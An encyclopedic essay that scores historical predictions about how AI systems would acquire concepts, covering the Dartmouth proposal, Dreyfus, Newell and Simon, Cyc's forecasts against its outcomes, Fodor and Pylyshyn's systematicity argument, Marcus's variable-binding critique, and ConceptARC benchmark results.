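# Predictions about how machines would acquire concepts, and how they turned out

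## What a prediction about concepts claims, and how to score it

Concept acquisition, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the process by which a machine comes to have general categories and relations, such as "bird", "inside" or "the same as", that it can apply to new cases. It has been a goal of AI since the field began. The workshop that gave the field its name met at Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, in the summer of 1956, and its organisers wanted to find out how to make machines "form abstractions and concepts" (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*).

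Over the next seven decades, researchers predicted which architecture (the fixed design of a system, as distinct from what it learns from data) would give machines concepts, and often which architectures never could. The record of these predictions is still useful because some arguments that an AI system is safe depend on the same kind of claim about what a given architecture can or cannot learn. Most of the predictions need to be made more precise before anyone can score them.

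### Concepts, and what makes one abstract

In *Concepts*, the philosopher Shea (2024) defines a concept as an element of thought that a thinker can recombine with others. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use either again in a different thought. Many theorists require this ability. On their view, anyone who has the concepts of Anji, Bryce and loving, and so can think that Anji loves Bryce, must also be able to think that Bryce loves Anji. Shea distinguishes a concept from the information stored with it, such as what a typical bird looks like, a few remembered birds, or a rough theory of why birds have wings. A machine could hold a great deal of such information without having anything it can reuse in a new combination.

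Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the usual view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, internal items that stand for things in the world. On a rival view, a concept is an ability, so having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw some inferences about them. When the question is whether a machine has a concept, people who hold the first view want to look inside the system, while those who hold the second are satisfied with observing its behavior.

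An abstract concept is a category or relation, such as "same", "inside" or "twice", that applies to cases unlike the ones it was learned from. Two red squares are the same, and so are two playings of a tune, though nothing about colour carries over to sound. People also extend everyday concepts by analogy, and *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives "mirror" and "shadow" as examples. A younger sister, for instance, can live in her brother's shadow.

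### Symbols, networks and the four camps

In a symbolic program, the programmer writes the concepts in by supplying symbols and rules for rewriting them. Symbols are discrete tokens such as INSIDE, and one possible rule is that if x is inside y, and y is inside z, then x is inside z. Given a coin inside a cup and the cup inside a box, the program concludes that the coin is inside the box. The rule applies to any three things because x, y and z are variables, to which the program can temporarily attach any item. This is called variable binding, and the survey *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) treats it as the typical means of abstraction.

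A neural network starts with no such rules. It consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and training changes the strengths until the outputs fit the examples. The first well-known one, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the 1950s, had 400 light sensors feeding about 1,000 units, which produced a single output, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Whatever a trained network has learned about "inside" is stored in connection strengths that nobody wrote, so a researcher has to search for it.

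Four camps have formed around these two kinds of system. The symbolic camp holds that concepts are symbols under rules, and that people should write them in or at least build in the machinery for handling them. Two of its leaders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, argued that enough structured facts and premises would eventually produce broad intelligence. The modular camp expects concepts to come from specialised parts, each with its own task or innate knowledge, such as knowledge of objects or number. The neuro-symbolic camp combines a trained network with explicit symbols, rules or program search, often using the network for perception and the symbols for reasoning. The scaling camp expects a general-purpose network to learn concepts by itself once it has enough size, data and computing power. The idea that concepts need senses and a body does not belong to any one camp.

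### Enough, or indispensable?

Newell and Simon made a sufficiency claim, which is a claim that a given design will be enough to produce concepts. A necessity claim is a claim that no system without a given design feature can acquire them. "A neural network will never grasp sameness" amounts to a necessity claim, because it implies that grasping sameness requires something that neural networks lack.

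One working system is enough to confirm a sufficiency claim, and it also refutes every claim that a feature it lacks is necessary. Failures settle much less, because a design's supporters can nearly always answer that the system was too small or had too few rules, and sometimes they are right. A design's success also doesn't show that the design was necessary. The program that reasons correctly about coins and cups shows that rules suffice for that job, but something else might have worked as well.

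### What a system does and how it does it

A capability test checks what a system can do, regardless of what happens inside it. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) is a typical example. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle is based on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

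A high score on such puzzles can overstate how well the solver grasps the intended concepts. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave 480 of them to three AI models and asked for the rule as well as the answer. OpenAI's o3, which received the grids as text, got 75.6% right when it could also run code; people got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the intended concept, against about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. In one puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer, but its rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often in the grid, sort them and return the second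 smallest, even though the numbers were arbitrary codes for colours.

The same experiment also showed the opposite error. When the models were given pictures instead of text, o3 produced the right grid only 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. It had often recognised the concept but drawn the grid incorrectly. Newer models have long overtaken these three, but the lesson about scoring applies however good the model is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that neither success nor failure on a single test proves whether a model has a capacity.

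A mechanism test checks how a system performs a task, usually by examining or altering its internal states. The rule a model states is only indirect evidence of how it works, although Beger and colleagues found that answer and rule agreed in over 90% of the cases they examined. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts and ran both sorts of test. The best model they tried, the openly available Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%, which one would not expect of a solver that had firmly grasped the rule.

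They then recorded the model's internal state after it had read each puzzle's examples, and compared these states across puzzles. Each comparison used three puzzles, two of which shared a label. If the labels were unrelated to the internal states, the matching pair would be closer than a mismatched pair 50% of the time. The figure reached 73.4% for labels that named the operation, such as recolouring or removing, and was 64.5% for the 16 concepts at the same layer of the network. The model had formed general groupings, but they matched the operations more closely than they matched the benchmark's concepts. Mondorf and colleagues call the finding correlational because they did not alter the internal states to see whether the answers changed.

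Their paper also includes a failure that proved little. They trained a small network from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, and it fully solved 2% of the puzzles. When they trained the same architecture on 24 examples of each puzzle, it fully solved 58.3%.

Neither sort of test can replace the other. Many quite different systems can produce the same outputs, as *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) stresses, so a capability test cannot identify the mechanism, and a system may use more than one mechanism. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models contain mechanisms that deserve to count as understanding alongside cruder rules of thumb.

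Suppose a researcher predicts in 1990 that by 2025 a machine will sort pairs of shapes into "same" and "different" because engineers will have built a comparison unit into it. In 2025 a machine does sort them, but its makers built in no comparison unit and instead trained a general-purpose network on millions of pictures. The researcher predicted the outcome correctly but was wrong about how it would be achieved, so the success is no reason to trust the researcher's next claim about comparison units. Suppose someone then examines the network and finds that training has shaped a few of its connections into something very like a comparison unit. The researcher's explanation is still wrong, because it said engineers would design the unit into the architecture, whereas the network learned it in training.

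### Turning a pronouncement into something testable

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) presents a scheme for judging such forecasts. It defines a prediction as any statement about future AI that could turn out false, and sorts predictions into four types.

| Type | What it states | Example about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | A milestone, usually with a date | By 2000 a machine will learn "twice" from three examples |
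| Scenario | If certain conditions hold, a certain outcome follows | If data become cheap, companies will stop writing concepts by hand |
| Plan | Whoever carries out this plan will reach the goal | A million hand-written rules will give a machine common sense |
| Issue or metastatement | A problem with some or all approaches, up to sheer impossibility, or a claim about the whole field | No network can learn "same" without variables |

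Sufficiency claims are mostly plans, and necessity claims fall under issues.

The scheme also classifies predictions by the method used to reach them, of which it lists six. A causal model derives the outcome from known causes. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it, as Moore's law does for the number of transistors on a chip. The outside view groups the case with similar-looking ones and expects it to turn out the same way. The remaining methods are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Armstrong and colleagues trust models more than anyone's judgement, because experts judge well mainly where they get quick feedback, and people who predict AI get hardly any. This is a reason to doubt predictions about concepts, which have relied heavily on philosophical argument and expert judgement.

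The most useful step in the scheme is to extract a statement that events could refute. Some famous arguments seem to contain no such statement. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding a word, and concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either. Searle set no limit on what such a computer could do, so no performance could count against the argument. Yet Armstrong and colleagues drew testable predictions from the intuitions around it. One was that researchers who credited simple symbol-handling programs with understanding would not succeed with that approach, and they scored this prediction as correct. Another was that a project using brain-like components would have a better chance, other things being equal, but they thought it was too early to judge that one.

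Someone extracting a testable claim from a prediction can cheat by exaggerating an opponent's claim until it is absurd or weakening a friend's until it is safe. The proposed remedy is to look for the most reasonable version that could turn out false, and to accept that it will often claim less than the original seemed to. Even if the author disowns that version, the proposal is still to judge the words as published and ignore later clarifications, since people tend to remember having been right.

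Forecasters also grade their own predictions generously. Nine volunteers assessed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009, split into 172 statements, and judged them true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments. Reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned gave scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

### The verdicts

Five verdicts apply from here on, and each describes the position in December 2026.

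- Right: what the prediction described has happened, and by the route it named, if it named one.
- Wrong: the deadline passed without the predicted result, the design failed a fair trial, or a clear counterexample appeared.
- Right outcome by another route: machines came to do what the prediction said they would, through a different design from the one it named.
- Not yet decided: the claim is clear enough to test, but the evidence is missing or points both ways.
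- Too vague to score: no reasonable reading of the words could turn out false.

A necessity claim with no end date can be refuted at any time but never conclusively confirmed. Scoring such a claim "right" means only that people had seriously tried to build a counterexample and none had appeared by the scoring date.

### Dartmouth against Dreyfus

The Dartmouth proposal is a good first case because almost anyone would have trusted it. Its four signatories were John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester, who had worked on the design of IBM's first mass-produced computer, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They divided the problem into seven topics and already knew that trying every possible answer in turn was hopeless. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, compared the whole field to alchemy in 1965 and argued that its programs would stall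 on ambiguity and context. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that, by any reasonable standard of the time, the proposal should have proved more accurate than Dreyfus, but it proved much less accurate. They suggest that the Dartmouth group went wrong because it understood certain concepts informally and could capture a little of that understanding in a formal model, so it assumed that the rest would follow.

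That judgement dates from 2014, when it was still possible to write that nobody had accomplished the tasks in the proposal. Machines now use language, and they solve many kinds of problem that only people could solve in 1955. The proposal's hope of "a significant advance" from ten men in one summer is almost too vague to score, and if it meant anything definite, it was badly optimistic. The proposal's central conjecture was that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. As a forecast about machines, the conjecture scores "right outcome by another route", because the systems that succeeded learned from data, and nobody first had to write down exactly what a concept is. That score is a little harsh on the signatories, who also listed as a topic how to arrange artificial neurons "so as to form concepts".

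Whether Dreyfus was right depends on which claim is extracted from his text. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reread the 1965 paper expecting little and found its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He noticed that Dreyfus often called something impossible for "a digital computer" when other passages show that he meant one programmed by the methods of the day. The criticism has held up well as a claim about those methods, but it is wrong as a claim about digital computers in general. Armstrong and colleagues marked Dreyfus down for suggesting that digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do.

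### What the sample leaves out

People remember predictions for their boldness, so a collection of famous ones will make the field look more reckless than it was. Muehlhauser found that the great period of hype ran from 1956 to 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate even that. They like to quote Herbert Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they seldom add that in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in work that required flexible handling of rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and Minsky vehemently denied having said it. Most early papers in the field contain no forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to write one. The later collections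 are also lopsided. Of 65 forecasts of human-level AI that he examined, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the subjects of a single series of interviews.

Scoring "the symbolists" against "the connectionists", as the two sides came to be known, would often mean counting the same person on both sides. The Dartmouth proposal speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules, and under its next heading discussed networks of neurons. Minsky built a machine that learned the way nerve nets do, then in 1969 co-wrote a book of proofs about what simple networks could not do.

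Authors also revise their terms. Dreyfus later said that he had never called AI's goals impossible. Such a revision may be a fair correction of careless readers or a retreat, and the only way to tell is to check the original wording. Hindsight also distorts scoring, because once something has happened, it is hard to believe that informed people could reasonably have expected anything else. For all these reasons, a count of right and wrong verdicts cannot serve as a success rate for the field or for any one camp. The sample is more useful as evidence of how such claims go wrong.

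## Writing the concepts in by hand

The Dartmouth group supposed that people could describe intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, but left open what form the description should take. Newell and Simon proposed an answer in their 1976 paper *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, which they called the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds structures made of symbols and runs processes that build, copy, change and erase them. The hypothesis is that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action.

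### What would count against each half

Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence "will prove upon analysis to be a physical symbol system", and "sufficient" to mean that any physical symbol system "of sufficient size can be organized further to ...". Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* reproduces the passage.

A generally intelligent system that turned out to work without symbols would refute the necessity claim. Because the claim is about what a system proves to be "upon analysis", testing it means examining the system's mechanism, and no exam result could settle the matter. A trained neural network is the obvious candidate. A weak defence of the hypothesis is that the network runs on a digital computer, which manipulates symbols at the lowest level. The same is true of anything a computer could run, so this defence leaves the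 claim with almost no content, and those symbols stand for connection strengths rather than for birds or cups. A better defence is that training may have produced something like symbols inside the network. Researchers can look for those, and the old argument that networks cannot combine concepts without them is still in dispute. On that reading, the necessity claim is not yet decided.

The sufficiency claim is harder to refute. It only requires a system that "can be organized further", so supporters can blame any failure on poor organisation. As worded, the claim is too vague to score. But many researchers drew a practical plan from it: write down enough of the world's concepts as symbols under rules, and expect general intelligence to follow. That plan can be tested, and one project tried it for about forty years.

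### How Cyc works

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc (the name comes from "encyclopedia") in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Two of his earlier programs had searched for new ideas, AM in mathematics and Eurisko in several fields, but both had eventually stopped finding them. Lenat blamed how little knowledge they started with. Expert systems, which hold a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, had a related weakness. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems at Stanford University, imagined a skin-disease program deciding that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. Cyc was supposed to supply the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it.

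*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of the facts that Lenat's staff entered by hand. You have to be awake to eat. If you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. The staff wrote each such fact as an axiom, a statement in a formal logic. An inference engine, the part of the program that derives new statements from stored ones, combined the axioms to answer questions.

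One of Lenat's examples concerns jobs. Cyc's knowledge base covered about a thousand occupations, with rules such as "surgeons are doctors" and "masons are builders". It also contained a general rule that, given two professions, either one is a special case of the other or they are likely to be independent. Suppose someone asks whether Ana, a surgeon, is also a mason. The reasoning goes like this:

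1. The engine checks whether surgeons are a kind of mason, or masons a kind of surgeon. "Surgeon" leads up to "doctor" and "mason" leads up to "builder", so neither is a case of the other.
2. The general rule therefore applies, and it gives "surgeons are rarely masons", a statement nobody typed in.
3. Since Ana is a surgeon, the engine concludes that she is probably not a mason.
4. This conclusion holds only by default. If the base also recorded that Ana had spent the summer laying bricks for pay, the engine would set that against it as an argument on the other side.

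The same check stops the engine from concluding that surgeons are rarely doctors. A thousand occupations form almost a million ordered pairs, but variable binding lets about a thousand rules and one generalisation replace a separate statement for each pair.

Most everyday facts have exceptions. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, but a heart surgeon can see a heart, and nobody can see a nose in the dark. Lenat's team therefore placed every axiom in one or more contexts, which are sets of statements that share assumptions. The axiom about noses belongs to a context that assumes, among other things, that there is enough light. A context for total darkness contains the statement that you cannot see anything. The two do not contradict each other, because importing the axiom about noses into the dark context also requires importing its assumption about light, which is false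 there. The axiom therefore does not imply that you can see noses in the dark.

The team arrived at this design by trial and error. At first it put all the axioms in one large pool and gave each a number for how certain it was. The scheme became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team replaced most of the numbers with comparisons, such as one assertion being less likely than another, and had the engine compare arguments for and against a conclusion. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, suggests that Lenat at first saw the main problem as how to search for correct inferences.

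### Lenat's forecasts

The original plan was unusually specific. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, proposed to encode about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, along with everything the writers had assumed their readers knew. A team of 10 to 50 people would then add the other 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying the most similar entry and editing it. At one paragraph per person per day, they expected this to take about 150 person-years. (Lenat later cited the article as 1986, and this is his estimate of the effort from that period.)

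They also said that if the team could not manage one article of each type within a few years, it would be time to rethink the whole project. In 1985 each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries, and they guessed that the number would eventually fall to about one for every ten articles.

Their own examples show why the work was slow. Someone writing an axiom has to choose between meanings that a reader hardly notices. The team found six possible meanings for the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The wings could be short in absolute length, short compared with other water birds' wings, or short compared with the rest of the grebe. The intended meaning in the encyclopedia was more complicated, that grebes have small wings for their body size compared with other water birds.

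In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum extended the plan to three stages. People would first write a broad knowledge base by hand. Once it was large enough, the system would learn faster by reading. After it had caught up with what humanity knew, it would have to do its own research. They thought the first two stages might take about a decade each and end in a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. They estimated that the hand-written base would need under a million frames (entries for single concepts, with slots for their properties), about 200 person-years and $50 million.

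Lenat and Feigenbaum based the million on three rough calculations. The first multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each to get 900,000. The second used Marvin Minsky's figure of four lasting memories an hour, which gives 800,000 over the 200,000 hours they allowed for growing up. The third came from a Japanese dictionary project. They believed 20–50% of the million would be enough for a useful system, though they admitted this rested on a guess about how evenly good analogies are spread among concepts.

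They were also fairly careful to state how confident they were. They called the evidence that difficult tasks need specific knowledge "overwhelming", but had only "a moderate basis" for the three stages and "suggestive evidence" that anyone could complete them by 2000. Two years later, in *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) reported half a million entries and expected five million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. Around then, he expected, it would become more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly by itself and from online texts. He jokingly gave the date as September 1, 1994.

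### What happened

By 1995 Lenat was reporting about a million axioms and 100,000 basic concepts, and he now hoped for great progress in learning and language over the next ten years. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes totals of about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million from Yuxi Liu's later history of the project, which is based on archival material. The table compares the forecasts with these figures and with earlier counts.

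| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | About 150 person-years (1985), then about 200 (1987) | About 600 by 2002, and 2,000 in all |
| Cost | $50 million (1987) | $60 million by 2002, and $200 million in all |
| Concepts | Under a million (1987) | About 100,000 in 1995, and 1.5 million in 2017 |
| Statements | About 50 million entries by the end of 1994 (1989) | About a million axioms in 1995, and 24.5 million rules in 2017 |
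| Learning mostly by itself and from texts | Around the end of 1994 (1989) | The breakthrough never came |

The counts of statements are hard to compare, because an "entry" in 1989 may not be the same thing as an axiom in 1995. Lenat also argued, fairly, that the number of axioms is misleading, since one good generalisation can replace a million of them. The count of concepts is clearer evidence. Lenat and Feigenbaum had said that fewer than a million would be enough, and perhaps only a fifth of that. By 2017 Cyc had 1.5 million, and it still depended on people to write its axioms. The forecast that a large enough hand-written base would let the system learn by reading was therefore wrong, even by Lenat and Feigenbaum's own estimate of "large enough".

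Lenat and Feigenbaum had said the project would take $50 million. Cyc received $200 million over four decades, four times their figure (without adjusting for inflation), and about ten times the labour. That is very little money by the standards of AI today, but it was much more than they had asked for, and few ideas in AI have had a fairer trial. The practical plan drawn from the sufficiency claim, that enough hand-written concepts would bring general intelligence, is therefore wrong too. The trial doesn't show why the plan failed. Symbols may have been the wrong medium, or they may have been a good one and people could not write them fast enough.

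Cyc worked, within limits. By 1995 Lenat had a prototype that checked personnel records for violations of common sense, such as employees hired before they were born. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system was meant to return suitable candidates with its reasoning for each. Lenat's partners had to add new medical information to the knowledge base for this project. People build ordinary expert systems in roughly the same way, and Cyc's known commercial uses were mostly of this kind. Cyc never appeared on public benchmarks, so outsiders could not tell how much its common sense contributed.

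### The claims about what machines would need

Lenat also made claims about what machines would need, and several of these have a clearer outcome than the forecasts about Cyc. He had turned to writing axioms by hand because he thought that language understanding and machine learning would probably never scale up otherwise. In 1995 he argued that statistics about which words occur together could not settle what "pen" means in "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box", and that a machine would need to know something about boxes and pens already. This claim was wrong, since language models, which learn by predicting text, now handle such sentences routinely without anyone having written axioms about pens for them.

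Lenat and Feigenbaum had favored writing concepts in by hand because they thought a system that knows very little cannot learn a lot quickly. They were partly right. A network that starts with no facts does learn slowly, in the sense that it needs far more text than any child hears. But they did not foresee that there would be enough text, and enough computing power to process it. They included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of vain wishes, next to the wish for a simple equation of thought.

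Their claim about breadth has held up better. They held that intelligent behaviour in unfamiliar situations requires a huge range of general knowledge to fall back on, as well as expertise in the task. People seriously tried to do without that range by building thousands of narrow expert systems, but the systems were brittle. The systems that now cope with unfamiliar tasks learned from text on almost every subject. The claim is therefore right so far, though a later system could still refute it. They also claimed in the same paper that much of an intelligent system's knowledge needs to be explicit, in a form that other rules can inspect and alter. That was wrong, since a language model stores most of its knowledge in connection strengths.

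Some of Lenat's predictions about applications came true without Cyc. He described a word processor that would flag a sentence about a boy resting his toes on a wooden "sock" and suggest "dock". He also thought that within a decade Cyc could help software catch an author who promised to return to a topic and never did. Software can now do both using trained networks, so these predictions are scored "right outcome by another route". In the same article, Lenat asked whether Cyc was necessary at all and answered that nobody knew and that people would find out from experience. It turned out not to be necessary for these uses.

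### Dreyfus and Smith

Hubert Dreyfus predicted long before Cyc that such a project would fail. He argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that everyday understanding does not consist of facts. In his view, people understand chairs because they can sit on them, pull them up to a table or stand on them to change a light bulb, and because they live among other people who do these things. He thought no list of facts about chairs, however long, could fully capture this know-how.

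He also argued that a program with many facts needs a way to pick out the ones that matter in its present situation. If it uses more rules to do this, it must also work out which of those rules apply, and so on without end. Dreyfus applied these arguments to Cyc in the 1992 edition, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had seen part of the difficulty. Asked how the system would find relevant knowledge efficiently, they wrote, "Our answer is to finesse it for now." They planned to wait until the program was finding good analogies by slow search, then study how people avoid that search and encode their methods too. Cyc's contexts were a partial solution, because an engine answering a question about weddings could ignore most of what the knowledge base contained about camping. But people have to describe each context with further axioms, and something still has to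 determine which context a new situation belongs to. Designers can settle that in advance when a doctor is asking about heart patients, but not for everything that might come up, which is where Dreyfus expected trouble.

Dreyfus was right that hand-written facts would not produce common sense, but his explanation is only partly right. If everyday understanding required a human body and a share in human life, a machine trained on text should not have acquired much of it, but language models have acquired a good deal. His narrower point, that a list of explicit statements is a poor way to capture this understanding, still holds. Language models do not contradict it, because nobody gave them such a list.

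The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith replied to Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He complained that they had gone from a few broad intuitions to a detailed construction plan without the theory needed to connect them. In particular, he said, they had no adequate account of what makes a symbol in the machine mean anything. Smith held that meaning depends on the situation and on how a system uses its representations while it takes part in the world. An encyclopedia doesn't use its entries this way, so its readers supply the understanding. He thought the same would be true of Cyc as planned.

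Some of this became standard practice at Cyc. By 1995 the team had found that it could not strip assertions of their context, and had rebuilt the system accordingly. Smith's doubt that the plan would give a machine general understanding has also held up. His deeper claim was that symbols have no meaning for the machine itself unless it participates in the world. In that form the claim is too vague to score because, like Searle's Chinese room argument, it sets no limit on what the machine could do.

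### The case for Cyc

Cyc's defenders usually praise it without claiming that Lenat's forecasts came true. Kenneth Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University who used Cyc's contents in his own systems, credited it with first showing that symbolic representation and reasoning could scale up to cover significant parts of common sense. He also noted that the much larger fact collections behind web search can express far less. They mostly store simple links, such as that Paris is the capital of France, whereas Cyc's logic can express what one person believes another wants. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of neural networks, conceded that Cyc had not become what Lenat hoped, but thought it had taken on the right problem. The economist Robin Hanson also defended Cyc in a 2008 debate on AI risk.

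Forbus's claim is reasonable but limited. Cyc is good evidence that people can write a great many everyday concepts in logic, and that a program can draw correct conclusions from them. Dreyfus and Smith would reply that this is the easy part. Because Cyc never underwent public testing, it is also hard to judge how significant the parts it covers are.

Lenat and Marcus made the last and most careful version of the case in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, which appeared a month before Lenat died in August 2023. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, including explaining its reasoning, weighing arguments for and against, and keeping track of context. They argued that language models produce plausible but not reliably correct answers, and that nobody can audit how the models reached them. Cyc can show each step of its reasoning and the source of each piece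 of knowledge.

Lenat and Marcus acknowledged the old drawback that a general inference engine is far too slow when its logic can express anything people can say in English. Most symbolic systems therefore use a simpler language. Cyc instead added many specialised reasoning modules, each fast on one kind of problem, and used general methods only when those failed. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with a language model. Cyc could check the model's answers and supply it with reliable training material, while the model could draft new axioms for Cyc and translate between English and logic. This would at last have given Cyc its second stage, learning from texts, by using a network that had learned to read without the hand-written concepts of the first stage.

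The paper's new claim is that any trustworthy general AI will have to combine a language model with a more formal kind of reasoning. This claim requires much less of Cyc than the forecasts of the 1980s did, and it has not been settled. The combination already works in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof that a language model wrote. But mathematicians had made their concepts exact long before, and a checker for everyday claims would first need a definition of what it means for a grebe to have small wings. Nobody has yet built a general AI that meets all 16 requirements, with or without hand-written knowledge.

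## Building in rules and variables

Someone who accepts that Cyc failed can still believe that symbols are indispensable. On this more modest view, a machine may learn its concepts from data, but its designers have to build in the machinery for combining them by rule. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who both thought that people think in something like an inner language, made the best-known argument for this view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Neural networks had come back into fashion, and the connectionists were proposing them as a new theory of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the mind could not be a network of that kind.

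### The argument from systematicity

Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The obvious explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, as the two sentences do.
3. Symbol systems have representations with parts, and processes that respond to how the parts are arranged. A network's representations have no such parts, so nothing in its design ties the ability to think one thought to the ability to think the other.
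4. Engineers could wire up a network so that it behaved as a symbol system. But then the symbol system would explain the thinking, and the network would merely implement it, as circuits implement a word processor.
5. So at the level where the mind represents the world, it is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence for systematicity is that native speakers never have the gaps in their language that a tourist with a phrase book has. The tourist can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animals don't have such gaps either, so that any creature able to pick out a square larger than a triangle could also learn to pick out a triangle larger than a square.

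To explain what networks lack, they compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. Since "A&B" literally contains "A", one operation handles this inference and every other of the same form. The network has one node labelled "A&B" and another labelled "A", and activity spreads between them. The "A&B" node has no parts, even though its label does, so an engineer could cut the link from "C&D" to "C" without changing the link from "A&B" to "A".

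For Fodor and Pylyshyn, the parts of an expression in a symbol system have to be physically present, and their arrangement has to cause what the system does next. They required the expressions that the machine works on to be explicit, but not the rules, since a symbolic machine can have its whole program in its wiring.

The third step of the argument is weak. Symbols do not guarantee systematicity either, because a programmer can easily write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John". The symbolic theory therefore also needs an assumption about which rules the mind has. The philosopher David Chalmers also objected to the argument's structure. If the reasoning applied to all networks, it would rule out networks that implement symbol systems, which Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed are possible.

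They were writing about minds and set no test for machines. The most reasonable testable version of their argument is that no system can combine concepts systematically unless it has structured representations and operations that respond to the structure. The verdict on this claim depends a great deal on whether "has" means that designers built in the representations and operations or only that the system contains them.

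### Where a learning network goes wrong

Gary Marcus made the argument more specific in *The Algebraic Mind*, first published in 2001, by identifying a task that a common type of network could not learn. The book's third chapter, *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003), describes training a small network to copy strings of four binary digits. All the training strings, such as 1010 and 0100, ended in 0. People who see such examples and are then given 1111 answer 1111, but the network usually answered 1110.

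The cause lies in backpropagation, the standard training method, which adjusts each connection according to its share of the error. The adjustment to the connection from unit *i* to unit *j* is

Δw = η × δ × a

where a is the activity of unit *i*, δ is the error assigned to unit *j*, and η is a constant that sets the speed of learning. The last input digit was always 0, so a was 0 and the connections leading from that unit never changed. The last output unit had only ever had 0 as its target, so it learned to stay off. What the other three output units learned about copying was no help, because the method trains the connections into each output unit separately. Marcus pointed out that the network's answer is mathematically sound, since the last digit had never been 1. People nevertheless treat the four columns alike.

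Extra experience with the last digit did not help. Marcus trained another network to invert all 16 possible strings when a switch was off, and to copy only strings ending in 0 when it was on, but it still could not copy 1111. By contrast, he and his colleagues had found that seven-month-old infants extend a pattern to new sounds. The infants listened for two minutes to syllables in an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga", or an ABB pattern. When they heard entirely new syllables, they paid attention longer if the pattern had changed.

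Marcus concluded that a mind needs operations over variables. It has to distinguish variables from the items that fill them, bind an item to a variable, and apply the same operation to any item, familiar or not. It also has to represent relations between variables and learn them from examples.

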